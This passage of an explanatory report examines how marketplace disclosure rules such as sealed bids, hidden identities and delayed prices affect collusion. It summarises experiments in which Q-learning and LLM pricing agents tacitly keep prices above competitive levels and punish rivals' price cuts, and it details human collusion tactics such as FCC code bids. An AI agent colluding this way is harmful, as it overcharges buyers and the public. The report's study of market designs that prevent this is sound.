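# Information Disclosure Rules Against Collusion in AI Agent Marketplaces

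## What a disclosure rule is, and why colluders need information

Competitors collude when they keep prices away from the competitive level, with sellers charging more or bidders offering less than they would as rivals. Collusion can also arise in an agent marketplace, where AI agents bid, set prices, buy supplies or negotiate for people or firms. The marketplace operator cannot observe participants' intentions but decides whether and how soon they see rivals' bids, names and past prices. Auction theorists and antitrust authorities, working on markets in which people made the decisions, have long advised operators to seal bids, hide identities, and delay or average price data so that competitors find it harder to monitor one another.

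Software now makes many pricing decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, where more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) have arrived more recently. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. It adds that firms also leave bidding and trading to algorithms. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), AI vendors now publish blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, inventory and pricing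 systems. These agents can prepare price changes for a human operator to approve.

### The fields of a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule determines who sees which information in a marketplace, when, how precisely, and with whose name attached. One way to specify a rule is to fill in six fields, as the table does for an invented freight marketplace where trucking firms' agents compete for loads in a reverse auction (sellers compete to supply a buyer, and the lowest offer wins).

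| Field | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Bids | Carriers never see losing offers |
| Prices | Carriers see the winning price for each load |
| Identities | The winner's name stays hidden from other carriers |
| Timing | The price appears seven days after the auction closes |
| Precision | The platform rounds the price to the nearest 50 dollars |
| Recipient | All registered carriers get this; the shipper sees every offer, with names, at once |

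Real marketplaces differ on each of these points. Amazon is relatively open, and Calvano and colleagues point out that a seller can look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query to its data interface. A disclosure rule also does not control everything a participant knows. A carrier in the freight example sees how many loads it won last month, hears from shippers who would like a discount, and may subscribe to a pricing service that its rivals also use. Hiding a price therefore helps only if participants cannot work it out from their other information.

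### Explicit and tacit collusion

In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree to keep prices away from the competitive level. In tacit collusion, they do this without communicating, each expecting the others to respond to a deviation. A deviation is a move that breaks the pattern for immediate gain, such as a price cut. The competitive level, or competitive benchmark, is the price or bid that results when each participant best responds to the others in a single round, which game theorists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium.

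The distinction matters in law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and firms that merely observe and react to each other's moves usually fall outside it. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) describes a case in between, in which firms may talk once to start a scheme and then run it without further communication. Economists would call this explicit collusion, but lawyers might call it a tacit agreement, and courts have not settled how far the law reaches. If agents raise prices without communicating at either stage, a prosecutor has little basis for a case, and preventing collusion depends more on the design of the market.

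Visible prices can let sellers collude without communicating. Green and colleagues discuss an example of two petrol stations whose prices are perfectly visible and can change instantly. Each station can respond immediately to a price cut by the other, so it would be unsurprising if both charged the monopoly price without ever discussing it. Such cases are rare, though. Canada's Competition Bureau found that petrol retailers there phoned one another to agree on prices and the timing of increases, even though every passing driver could read their prices. Visible prices made cheating easy to spot, but the retailers apparently still had to talk to settle when to raise prices and by how much.

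### Agree, detect, punish

The standard account of what colluders must do comes from the economist George Stigler, whose *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treated the policing of a collusive agreement as a problem in the theory of information. His argument contains three tasks, though he did not number them.

Colluders have to agree on terms, detect deviations and punish them. Buyers differ in the size and urgency of their orders, so the most profitable scheme is a whole price structure rather than a single price, and the more detailed it is, the harder it is to agree on. Detection is necessary because any member who can secretly undercut the others earns more than by conforming. Stigler wrote little about punishment because he thought detection was largely enough: once a cut is no longer secret, the other sellers match it and the cutter loses the advantage. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*,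 a later report for the European Commission (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), reflects stricter theory. It requires that retaliation cost the deviator enough to deter the cut, and that the other sellers find it in their own interest to retaliate when the time comes.

Monitoring is colluders' ability to observe one another's actions and so detect deviations. Most of Stigler's article is about how monitoring works when sellers cannot see each other's prices. Sellers can learn of rivals' secret discounts from buyers, for example. If a rival hears of any given discount with probability $p$, it hears of at least one among $n$ discounts with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$, that probability is 63% for discounts to 100 customers and 99.996% for 1,000. Rivals are therefore likely to discover discounts given to many small buyers, so sellers offer secret price cuts to a few large buyers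 instead.

The other clue to cheating is lost business. *Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains the inference with a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may put it down to luck, but a player who loses 400 in 1,000 will eventually conclude that the die is unfair. A seller who loses customers must likewise judge whether the cause is bad luck or a rival's secret price cut. Stigler calculated how much business a cheat can take before the seller becomes suspicious, which he assumed happens when the seller's losses, and one rival's gains, run more than a standard deviation above normal. With two sellers and 20 buyers who return to their usual supplier 95% of the time, a secret price cutter can win extra business worth 6.9% of average sales without arousing suspicion. With 400 buyers the figure drops to 1.5%, because luck averages out. With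 20 buyers who return only 80% of the time it rises to 12.6%, because frequent switching makes the cheat's gains harder to notice.

When an operator publishes prices, colluders don't have to infer whether one of them has cut its price. Stigler's example was the government tender, in which officials open the bids in public and read out each bidder's name and price. He called this the "ideal instrument" for detecting price cuts and predicted that collusion would work better against such buyers than against others.

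### When collusion pays

A simple calculation shows why colluders need information. Two sellers offer the same product and, while they collude, split a profit of 100 per period equally. A seller who slightly undercuts the other takes the whole 100 for one period. The other seller then starts a permanent price war, and profits are zero from the next period on.

How much the future counts depends on the discount factor, written $\delta$: a number between 0 and 1 for the weight that a participant gives to the next period relative to this one. A seller who keeps colluding earns

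$$50 + 50\delta + 50\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{50}{1-\delta}.$$

A seller who deviates earns 100 and then nothing. Collusion therefore holds when

$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 100, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, colluding is worth 500 to each seller and deviating is worth 100, so neither has reason to deviate. At $\delta = 0.4$, colluding is worth only about 83, and both would deviate. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same threshold for any collusive price up to the monopoly price, and show that it becomes $1 - 1/n$ with $n$ sellers. Three sellers need a discount factor of at least two thirds, because a seller who deviates gives up a smaller share of future collusive profit and takes a larger share from its rivals now.

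These thresholds are low. If a seller discounts the future only by an interest rate of 10% a year and resets its price daily, its discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9997. Impatience alone will rarely stop such a seller from colluding. But the calculation assumes that sellers can detect when a rival undercuts the collusive price, and collusion might fail if they can't.

Suppose instead that the rival notices a price cut only with probability $q$ in each period. A cheat now collects 100 per period until caught, which is worth $100/(1-\delta(1-q))$, and the condition becomes $\delta \ge 1/(1+q)$. With certain detection, the threshold is still one half. It rises to 0.67 with $q = 0.5$ and 0.91 with $q = 0.1$, and with no chance of detection no discount factor is high enough. A delay before the rival sees the price also raises the threshold. Assuming that price wars never end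 also makes collusion look easier to sustain. If the punishment lasts only five periods and the sellers barely discount, a single cut gains 50 and risks five times 50, so it is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below one in five. Even very patient sellers therefore need good information, unless they are willing to punish for a long time.

Any disclosure rule is limited by what sellers can learn from their own sales. In the example, the victim of a price cut sells nothing, so it would notice the cut without seeing any rival's price. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that what matters is what firms can infer from the available data, and that when demand is steady, a seller's own sales reveal the deviation. Hiding prices hinders collusion only where sales also change for other reasons.

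The condition's second limitation is that it establishes when a high price can last, but not whether two sellers will ever reach one. Theory is of little help with that question, so researchers have turned to experiments, mostly with two kinds of AI agent.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

A Q-learning agent is a simple program that learns by trial and error how much each price or bid earns. It keeps a table with one row for each situation, or state, and one column for each price that it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in state $s$ and pricing well from then on. After every period the agent corrects the one cell that it has just used. In the rule that Calvano and colleagues use, the old estimate moves part of the way towards a target $T$:

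$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(T - Q_t(s,a)\bigr), \quad\text{where}\quad T = \pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a').$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how much new experience changes the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 400, the profit is 50, the highest estimate for the next state is 420, $\delta$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.15. The target is 50 + 0.9 × 420, or 428, and the new estimate is 400 + 0.15 × 28, or 404.2. Most of the time the agent charges the price with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks a price at random, which it does often at first and less often over time.

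A disclosure rule affects such an agent through its state. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the state was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, this gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. The agent can respond to a rival's price cut only because the market discloses the rival's price.

Each of their experiments ran 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0 (the competitive benchmark) to 1 (full monopoly profit). Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, average profits were between 0.7 and 0.9. High profits alone could result from a failure to learn, so the researchers also tested whether the agents punished price cuts. Once the agents had settled, the researchers forced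 one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other agent then cut its own price, in one example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54, and both agents returned to their earlier prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the deviating agent worse off than before.

Two further tests fit the theory well. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit measure fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, and about 0.12 of that 0.16 could come from the coarse grid of prices. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival, also ended near the competitive benchmark. Removing memory is similar to hiding prices, but it also removes the agent's record of its own last price.

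An obvious weakness of the experiment as a model of a working marketplace is that the agents took so long to settle. At a mid-range setting they needed 850,000 periods on average, which is more than a year and a half for a seller that reprices once a minute. Few firms would wait that long, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Agents that read the market as text

An LLM agent uses a large language model to read the market's history as text and reason about its next move. It needs no training period in the market. Fish and colleagues put such agents into nearly the same simulated market. In every period, each agent received a written prompt with a goal (to maximize the user's profit in the long run), its unit cost, a ceiling on what customers would pay, and a record of the last 100 periods with all sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt also included the plans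 and insights the agent had written down in the previous period, because the model otherwise remembers nothing between calls. The agent then wrote out its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The two agents could not talk to each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

The researchers ran GPT-4 agents in 21 markets of 300 periods for each of two prompts. One prompt told the agent to avoid actions "which undermine profitability"; the other reminded it that pricing below a competitor typically sells more. With unit costs at 1, the competitive benchmark is a price of 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts produced prices above the competitive benchmark. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69. The profitability prompt led to substantially higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price, and to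 profits close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profitability prompt on the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, still above the competitive benchmark.

It is less clear that these agents collude in Stigler's sense, where detecting and punishing price cuts keeps the price high. When the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by 0.039 on average, a real but small effect compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents also priced lower after their rival had priced lower. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price in the next period was about 0.01 lower under the profitability prompt and about 0.002 lower under the undercutting prompt. Agents may react more strongly to a blatant cut than to these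 small everyday movements, but their response looks mild compared with that of the Q-learning agents. If high prices come more from a general reluctance to undercut than from watching the rival, hiding the rival's price will achieve less.

The evidence on patience is also mixed. Fish and colleagues told agents with the undercutting prompt to prefer profit received sooner, and prices barely changed (1.685 against 1.689). In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, pairs of patient LLM agents raised prices by 22% with DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with a recent closed-source model, while pairs of short-sighted agents lowered them. The two results may be compatible, because Fish and colleagues' instruction still asked agents to maximize profits over many periods. It also led them to write about price wars more often, which suggests that mentioning discounting drew their attention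 to the future.

Prices also depend on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, with the same prompts and number of runs. The profitability prompt again led to higher prices, with 76% of its runs ending above the competitive benchmark, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price fell below the benchmark, and 29% of runs exceeded it. The prompt's wording therefore affected prices in both models, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did not repeat the earlier result of collusive prices under both prompts.

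The form in which an agent receives its data may matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues studied a market with identical products, where most standard learning programs end up charging little more than cost. LLM agents that read raw price histories, including rivals' prices, and set a price every period kept prices well above that level. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally set probabilities over a range of prices, moved towards the competitive level. The lack of rivals' prices may not explain this difference, because the two designs also differed in how often the agents decided and in the kind of output they gave, and at least one version that settled near the competitive level could see rivals' prices.

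## Sealed bids and open bidding

The most basic choice in an auction's disclosure rule is whether bidders see each other's bids while the auction is running. In an ascending, or English, auction, the price rises in the open until one bidder is left. In a sealed auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Economists usually recommend sealed first-price bidding where bidders are likely to collude. *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren, 2019) calls this view the consensus in the literature.

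### A bidding ring in a single auction

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree before an auction not to compete in it. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 6, and the seller has set a reserve price (the lowest it will accept) of 2. Without a ring, an ascending auction ends at about 8, when the bidder with value 8 drops out, and the winner gains about 2. With a ring, the members choose the bidder with value 10 as the winner and the other two stay out. The winner pays 2 and gains 8.

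Suppose the member with value 8 cheats. In an ascending auction, the chosen winner sees the rival bid and can keep bidding up to 10, so the cheat would have to pay at least 10 for something it values at 8. The chosen winner can detect and punish the cheating before the sale ends, without needing a later auction to retaliate, so the ring holds even if its members care nothing about the future.

In a sealed first-price auction, a chosen winner who trusts the ring bids 2. The member with value 8 can then bid 2.01 and gain 5.99, and the chosen winner finds out too late to respond. Bidding higher would protect the chosen winner somewhat, but the second member could still profitably outbid any bid clearly below 8. Hinloopen and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the two highest values are almost equal, the chosen winner cannot pay less than the second-highest value in any equilibrium.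 In the example, the second-highest value is 8, which is also the price without a ring.

| Format | What the chosen winner does | What the member with value 8 must do to win | Result for that member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | Stays in up to 10, pays 2 if nobody else bids | Outlast the chosen winner and pay at least 10 | Loses at least 2 |
| Sealed second-price | Bids 10, pays 2 if nobody else bids | Bid above 10 and pay 10 | Loses 2 |
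| Sealed first-price | Bids 2, pays 2 | Bid 2.01 and pay 2.01 | Gains 5.99 |

Sealing bids weakens a ring only when the winner also pays its own bid. In a sealed second-price auction (the middle row), the ring's chosen winner can submit a high bid that deters cheating and still pay only the reserve price. Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, concluded that this format greatly facilitates collusion, even when the chosen winner does not have the highest value. In the example, the ring could choose the member with value 6, who could then bid 11. The member with value 10 would have to pay 11 to win, and the chosen winner would still pay 2 as long as the others stay out.

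Robinson shows that a ring can hold in an ascending auction, but it may not, because the same auction has many other equilibria in which the ring breaks down. Hinloopen and colleagues point out that a member who stays out of the bidding is playing a weakly dominated strategy. It would never do worse by bidding up to its own value, and it could win at a low price if the chosen winner dropped out early.

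The argument also assumes that the members know each other's values, but each might exaggerate in order to be chosen. In Graham and Marshall's 1987 solution, as summarised by Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2008), the ring hires an outside agent to run a second-price auction among its members before the real one. This "knockout" identifies the member with the highest value, and it works for rings in both ascending and sealed second-price auctions. *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003) reports that McAfee and McMillan later studied sealed first-price auctions and found that a ring can collude fully if its members can pay each other, but only to a very limited extent if they cannot. These first-price schemes still need a way to stop members from cheating, such as the threat of competitive bidding in later auctions.

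Hinloopen and colleagues tested Robinson's prediction on 144 students in Amsterdam. The students bid in groups of three, knew each other's values, and received a non-binding agreement that only the member with the highest value would bid. At least one other member bid anyway in 92% of the first-price auctions and 68% of the ascending ones. The average price was 98% of the second-highest value in the first-price auctions and 58% in the ascending ones. But someone other than the highest-value bidder won more often in the first-price auctions. In a second study, which kept the same students together from round to round, the rings broke down at the same rates.

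The difference between formats is large and in the predicted direction, but most rings failed in both. Earlier laboratory studies in which bidders could talk beforehand had found little or no difference. Hinloopen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that some of those experiments did not let ring members cheat and some used a sealed second-price auction instead of an ascending one.

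### Taking turns

In many marketplaces the same bidders meet in one auction after another, so a ring can punish cheating later even if it cannot do so during the sale. The simplest scheme is bid rotation, in which the members take turns winning. Suppose that two bidders value every item at 10 and the reserve price is again 2. Competition would push the price to 10 and leave them with nothing. If they alternate, each gains 8 in every second auction. A bidder who cheats when it is the other's turn gains 7.99 at once, but the two then compete forever and earn nothing. A bidder who waits for its turn can expect

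$$8\delta + 8\delta^3 + 8\delta^5 + \dots = \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta^2}.$$

Ignoring differences of a cent, waiting is better when $\delta + \delta^2 \ge 1$, that is, when the discount factor $\delta$ is at least 0.62. With $n$ bidders, the one that has just won is the most tempted, because it has the longest wait. The condition becomes $\delta^{n-1} + \delta^n \ge 1$, so the threshold is 0.75 for three bidders and 0.86 for five. A bidder in daily auctions would easily meet all of these thresholds.

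Bidders also need very little information to rotate. A bidder who offers the agreed price on its turn and loses knows that somebody has cheated, even if the marketplace publishes nothing. Bergemann and Hörner note in *Should Auctions Be Transparent?* (2010) that sufficiently patient bidders can always rotate, even if each learns only whether it won or lost. If the marketplace announces the winner's name, the other members also learn who cheated and can all respond at once.

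A fixed rotation is wasteful for the ring when values change from auction to auction, because the bidder whose turn it is may not value the item much. Aoyagi designed a more flexible scheme for two bidders. Before each auction, they report their values to a "center", which tells the one with the higher report to bid the reserve price and the other to stay out. To discourage exaggerated reports, the scheme may respond to a win by switching to rules that favour the other bidder for a fixed number of auctions. If either bidder disobeys an instruction, both return to competitive bidding permanently. In first-price auctions with independent values, sufficiently patient bidders earn strictly more this way than under any scheme that ignores past reports.

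Aoyagi first assumes that everyone can see all the bids, but adds that the results hold if the auctioneer announces only the winner's identity. The bidders could even report the outcome to the center themselves. The scheme depends on communication before each auction, which makes it explicit collusion. According to Aoyagi, Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn proved that in first-price auctions without a reserve price, bidders who never communicate can still do better than under McAfee and McMillan's unchanging scheme. Blume and Heidhues (2008), in *Modeling Tacit Collusion in Auctions*, likewise found that patient bidders who see only the identities of past winners can collude without communicating about their strategies.

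Hiding the losing bids can still raise revenue, even though it does not prevent rotation. Bergemann and Hörner modelled repeated first-price auctions in which each bidder's value is either high or low and never changes. They excluded collusive strategies and let bidders respond only to their beliefs about each other's values. When all bids are public, a bidder with a high value may bid as if its value were low, so that its rivals expect weak competition and lower their own later bids. If there are enough bidders, there is always an equilibrium in which every bidder bids as if its value were low and the seller earns little. That equilibrium disappears when each bidder learns only its own result. If the marketplace publishes only the winning bid, both the low-revenue equilibrium and an efficient, high-revenue one are possible.

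### Timber sales and latrine emptying

The US Forest Service has sold timber through both open and sealed auctions, so its records can be used to study the effect of sealing bids. *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano, 2011) found that the sealed auctions attracted more small bidders, sold more of the timber to them, and could also bring in more revenue.

Athey and colleagues could explain the pattern, including the higher revenue, without assuming that sealing broke up rings among the larger buyers. In their model, bidders first decide whether an auction is worth entering. A strong bidder in an open auction can always respond to a weak one, so a small firm has little reason to take part. In a sealed first-price auction, the strong bidder may bid too low and lose. With estimated parameters, the model matched the size of the effects as well as their direction.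 Sealing can evidently help a seller without disrupting any collusion, although new entrants would also make collusion harder for a ring that did not include them.

A field experiment in Dakar, Senegal, tested the choice of format more directly. Houde, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfect Competition and Sanitation*, worked with the government to create a platform on which truck operators bid to empty household latrines. A trade association controlled prices in most of the city, and prices were 40% lower in an adjacent municipality outside its control. For each of more than 5,000 auctions, the platform randomly invited between 5 and 21 operators and randomly chose one of two formats. Half of the auctions used only sealed bids. In the other half, the platform sent bidders the lowest standing bid every 15 minutes and let them revise their own, then took sealed bids for the last 10 minutes.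 Neither format revealed bidders' names.

Many operators avoided competing even when they could not see any rival's bid. Of the sealed auctions with more than one bid, 24% ended in a tie, mostly because bidders chose the same round numbers. Two prices, 25,000 and 30,000 CFA francs, accounted for 53% of winning sealed bids. A slightly lower bid could have raised a bidder's chance of winning by as much as 20%. Round prices were already customary in the garages where truckers met their clients, so bidders could aim for the same price without any information from the platform.

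The auctions with revisable bids were 9 percentage points less likely to end at one of these round prices and 9 points less likely to end in a tie. Some bidders waited until the end and then undercut the lowest offer. This seems to contradict Robinson, but the ring argument depends on members being able to respond when they are undercut, as they could in a fully open auction. On this platform they could not respond to a late undercut, because the last 10 minutes were sealed.

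Houde and colleagues interpret the round bids as tacit collusion. They acknowledge that unsophisticated bidding could produce the same pattern, but consider this less likely because the behaviour persisted among operators who had received several hundred invitations. They classified only about a quarter of active bidders as competitive, and estimated that inviting only bidders who behaved competitively would lower the average winning bid by 3,000 CFA francs. The two bidding formats, by contrast, produced similar prices.

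### Learning agents in sealed tenders

Q-learning agents can also keep prices high in sealed auctions. *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated a government repeatedly buying the same service through a reverse auction. Two sellers with no costs each submitted a sealed offer from 0 to 1, in steps of 1/6, and split the contract if they tied. After 100,000 auctions, the average offer across 100 simulations was about 0.6, compared with a competitive benchmark of 1/6. Tai puts the sellers' profits at about three times the competitive level.

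The coarse price grid inflates that multiple. If both sellers offer 2/6, each earns 1/6 on average, and a seller who undercuts to 1/6 wins the whole contract but still earns only 1/6. Offers of 2/6 are therefore also an equilibrium of a single auction with two sellers. An average of 0.6 is a little less than double this competitive price, which is still a large overcharge.

Offers were sealed only while each auction was running. Before the next auction, the agents saw both offers from the previous one, much as they would if officials opened tenders in public. In one simulation where the sellers had settled on 2/3, an agent whose rival had dropped to 1/2 would respond by offering 1/6. Tai thinks this suggests punishment, and the agent could not have done it without information about the previous round. The experiment shows that sealed bidding with full publication afterwards does not stop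 these agents from colluding. It did not include an open auction for comparison, or a version in which sellers learned only whether they had won.

High offers alone would be weak evidence of collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning agents in one setting produced prices well above the competitive level without punishing deviations. The more likely cause was market power arising from the market's structure. Two other settings did show signs of tacit collusion, but some of the excess over the competitive price remained even after the researchers made the agents short-sighted.

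Other learning agents have been less prone to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025) models public tenders in which each agent chooses between a fair price and a collusive one, and collusion is profitable only if every agent joins in. The paper tested several more advanced learning methods and found that awarding the contract to the lowest bidder was "generally resilient" to tacit coordination, though not immune. The model also assumes that data on past tenders are available. The difference from Tai's result may therefore be due more to the learning method and the choice of prices than to what the agents can see.

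The payment rule also may not affect learning agents as theory predicts for a bidding ring. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that Q-learning bidders colluded in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. A marketplace that adopted sealed first-price bidding on Robinson's advice could therefore be choosing the format in which such agents collude more.

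In Tai's simulations, adding a third selling agent lowered the average offer from 0.6 to about 2/6, with no change in disclosure. This removed more than half of the excess over the benchmark of 1/6.

### LLM agents as bidders

Much practical advice on auction formats is based on how people behave, so it matters whether LLM agents find the same formats difficult. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models in seven auction settings with published experiments on people. Each agent learned its value for the item, or received a noisy signal of it, and was told to maximize its expected profit. The researchers measured how far bids were from the theoretical prediction, as a percentage of the average predicted bid. The table gives the results for sealed auctions in which bidders' values were private and independent.

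| Bidders | Deviation in first-price auctions | Deviation in second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

People and the three large models without extended reasoning all did worse in first-price auctions, where the best bid depends on what others will do, than in second-price auctions, where bidders only have to bid their own value. Ascending auctions were easier still. In a setting with related values, GPT-4o's deviation fell from 10.7% with sealed second-price bids to 0.8% with a rising price. In 8 of 10 pairwise comparisons among five formats, the format that was harder for people was also harder for GPT-4o. But in second-price auctions, people mostly bid too much, while GPT-4o mostly bid too little.

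GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, made almost no mistakes in the sealed private-value auctions, so there was hardly anything to rank. If newer agents resemble it, theory will predict their bids in a single auction better than human experiments will. That would seem to favour Robinson's argument, which relies on bidders recognising when cheating is profitable, but Shah and colleagues did not test that argument. Their main auctions were one-off, with no ring and no earlier results to respond to. In an additional test of repeated sealed auctions, bidders who saw past outcomes showed no meaningful learning, but this is weak evidence about agents explicitly instructed to maximize long-run profit.

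In their eBay-style simulation, the agents placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period when the closing time was fixed, but only 7% when a late bid extended the auction. Last-minute bidding helped competitive truckers in Dakar undercut the others, so extending the auction could protect a ring by giving its chosen winner time to respond. The effect would be weaker on a site like eBay, where each bidder can set a maximum in advance and the system automatically bids up to it.

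Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, tested LLM agents in repeated Dutch auctions, in which the price moves until somebody accepts it. The platform posted payouts, and the agents, who could not communicate, decided when to accept one. An agent that waits longer for a better payout risks losing the job to a rival, so high payouts require several agents to hold back. With few bidders, the agents achieved prices above the competitive level. Some settled on an obvious moment to accept, and others followed patient strategies that matched the incentives in Tolety's model. With more bidders, prices returned to the competitive level, as the model predicted.

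A Dutch auction is strategically close to a sealed first-price auction, because bidders learn nothing about their rivals' intentions until the first acceptance ends the sale. Tolety's result therefore suggests that hiding bids during an auction does not stop a small group of LLM agents from colluding over a series of them. It does not show how much the agents relied on knowing when earlier auctions ended and at what price. To separate the effect of that information from the effect of sealing, an experimenter would need to run the same agents in open and sealed auctions and vary what they learn after each sale. Tolety argues that changing the structure of the market can work better than limiting the agents' capabilities. For an operator with only a few bidders, attracting more may do more to prevent collusion than sealing bids.

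## Messages carried by bids, listings and chat

Sealing bids limits what bidders learn about each other's prices, but bidders can still send messages through whatever the marketplace publishes. Suppose a bidder offers $313,378 for a licence. The last three digits make almost no difference to what it pays, so it can use them to tell a rival something. A bidder can do the same with any other field that it can vary freely and rivals can see, such as a footnote, a planned start date or a comment box.

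Messages mainly help competitors agree on terms, the first of Stigler's three tasks. They matter most when competitors meet in hundreds of markets at once, because they must also settle who gets which market, which is hard to do through prices alone.

### Licence numbers in the last digits

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio spectrum licences in 1994. It offered many licences at once in a multi-round ascending auction. Bidders could raise the price of any licence in any round, and the auction closed only when a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies the auction held from August 1996 to January 1997, in which 153 bidders competed for 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. Bids were in whole dollars,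 and every market had a number.

Two bidders, USWest and McLeod, wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod held the high bids in Waterloo and Marshalltown, Iowa, at $287,000 and $56,000.

| Round | Bidder | Market | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod | Rochester | $795,000 |
| 59 | USWest | Rochester | $875,000 |
| 59 | USWest | Waterloo | $313,378 |
| 60 | McLeod | Waterloo | $345,000 |
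| 62 | McLeod | Rochester | $963,000 |
| 64 | USWest | Rochester | $1,059,000 |
| 64 | USWest | Marshalltown | $62,378 |
| 65 | McLeod | Marshalltown | $69,000 |

USWest's bid in Waterloo forced McLeod to pay $58,000 more to get its position back, and USWest used the bid's last three digits to signal why. McLeod bid once more in Rochester, and USWest repeated the warning in Marshalltown. McLeod then gave up, and USWest won Rochester. Cramton and Schwartz call this a code bid. It combined a punishment with a message giving the reason, and it cost USWest nothing once McLeod had retaken the two licences.

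Bidders might not need such messages if the items were identical. Cramton and Schwartz describe an ascending auction in which two bidders each want two identical items and can see how many the other is still bidding for. Each does better by immediately settling for one item than by driving up the price to win both, so under their assumptions the auction ends at once at a price of about zero. When the licences all differ, there is no such obvious way to split them, so bidders first have to find out who wants what.

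The researchers searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of retaliation. The retaliating bidder used market numbers in 23 of them. In one of the other 14, NorthCoast was competing with NextWave for Canton, Ohio, when it suddenly outbid NextWave in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for about 100 rounds. NextWave could work out the reason without a code. It took Harrisburg back and let NorthCoast have Canton.

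Retaliation succeeded in 12 of the 23 bouts with codes and 7 of the 14 without, or about half the time in each case. The comparison is rough because Cramton and Schwartz did not look for uncoded retaliation in the first 40 rounds, and they left out some uncoded cases that worked so quickly they might have been coincidence. Still, it gives little reason to think that banning the digits would have stopped the retaliation.

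The effect on revenue is hard to measure. Cramton and Schwartz compared the licences won through retaliation with similar ones and estimated a direct loss of $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But a credible threat of retaliation may also lower prices in markets where nobody carries it out. Six bidders signalled regularly, and they won licences covering about 40% of the spectrum by population. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid an average of $2.52 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34. After adjustments for market characteristics and for one unusually high-paying bidder, the averages were $3.06 and $4.41. On the third block, which was reserved for small firms and more competitive, the two groups paid almost the same before such adjustments. The six may have been better at finding cheap licences. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence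 circumstantial and make no claim about what the bidders intended.

### Fares that nobody could buy

US airlines had a richer set of fields to use. Their jointly owned Airline Tariff Publishing Company (now ATPCO) collected fares from nearly all of them and sent changes at least once every weekday to the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), eight airlines used this service to negotiate prices from at least April 1988.

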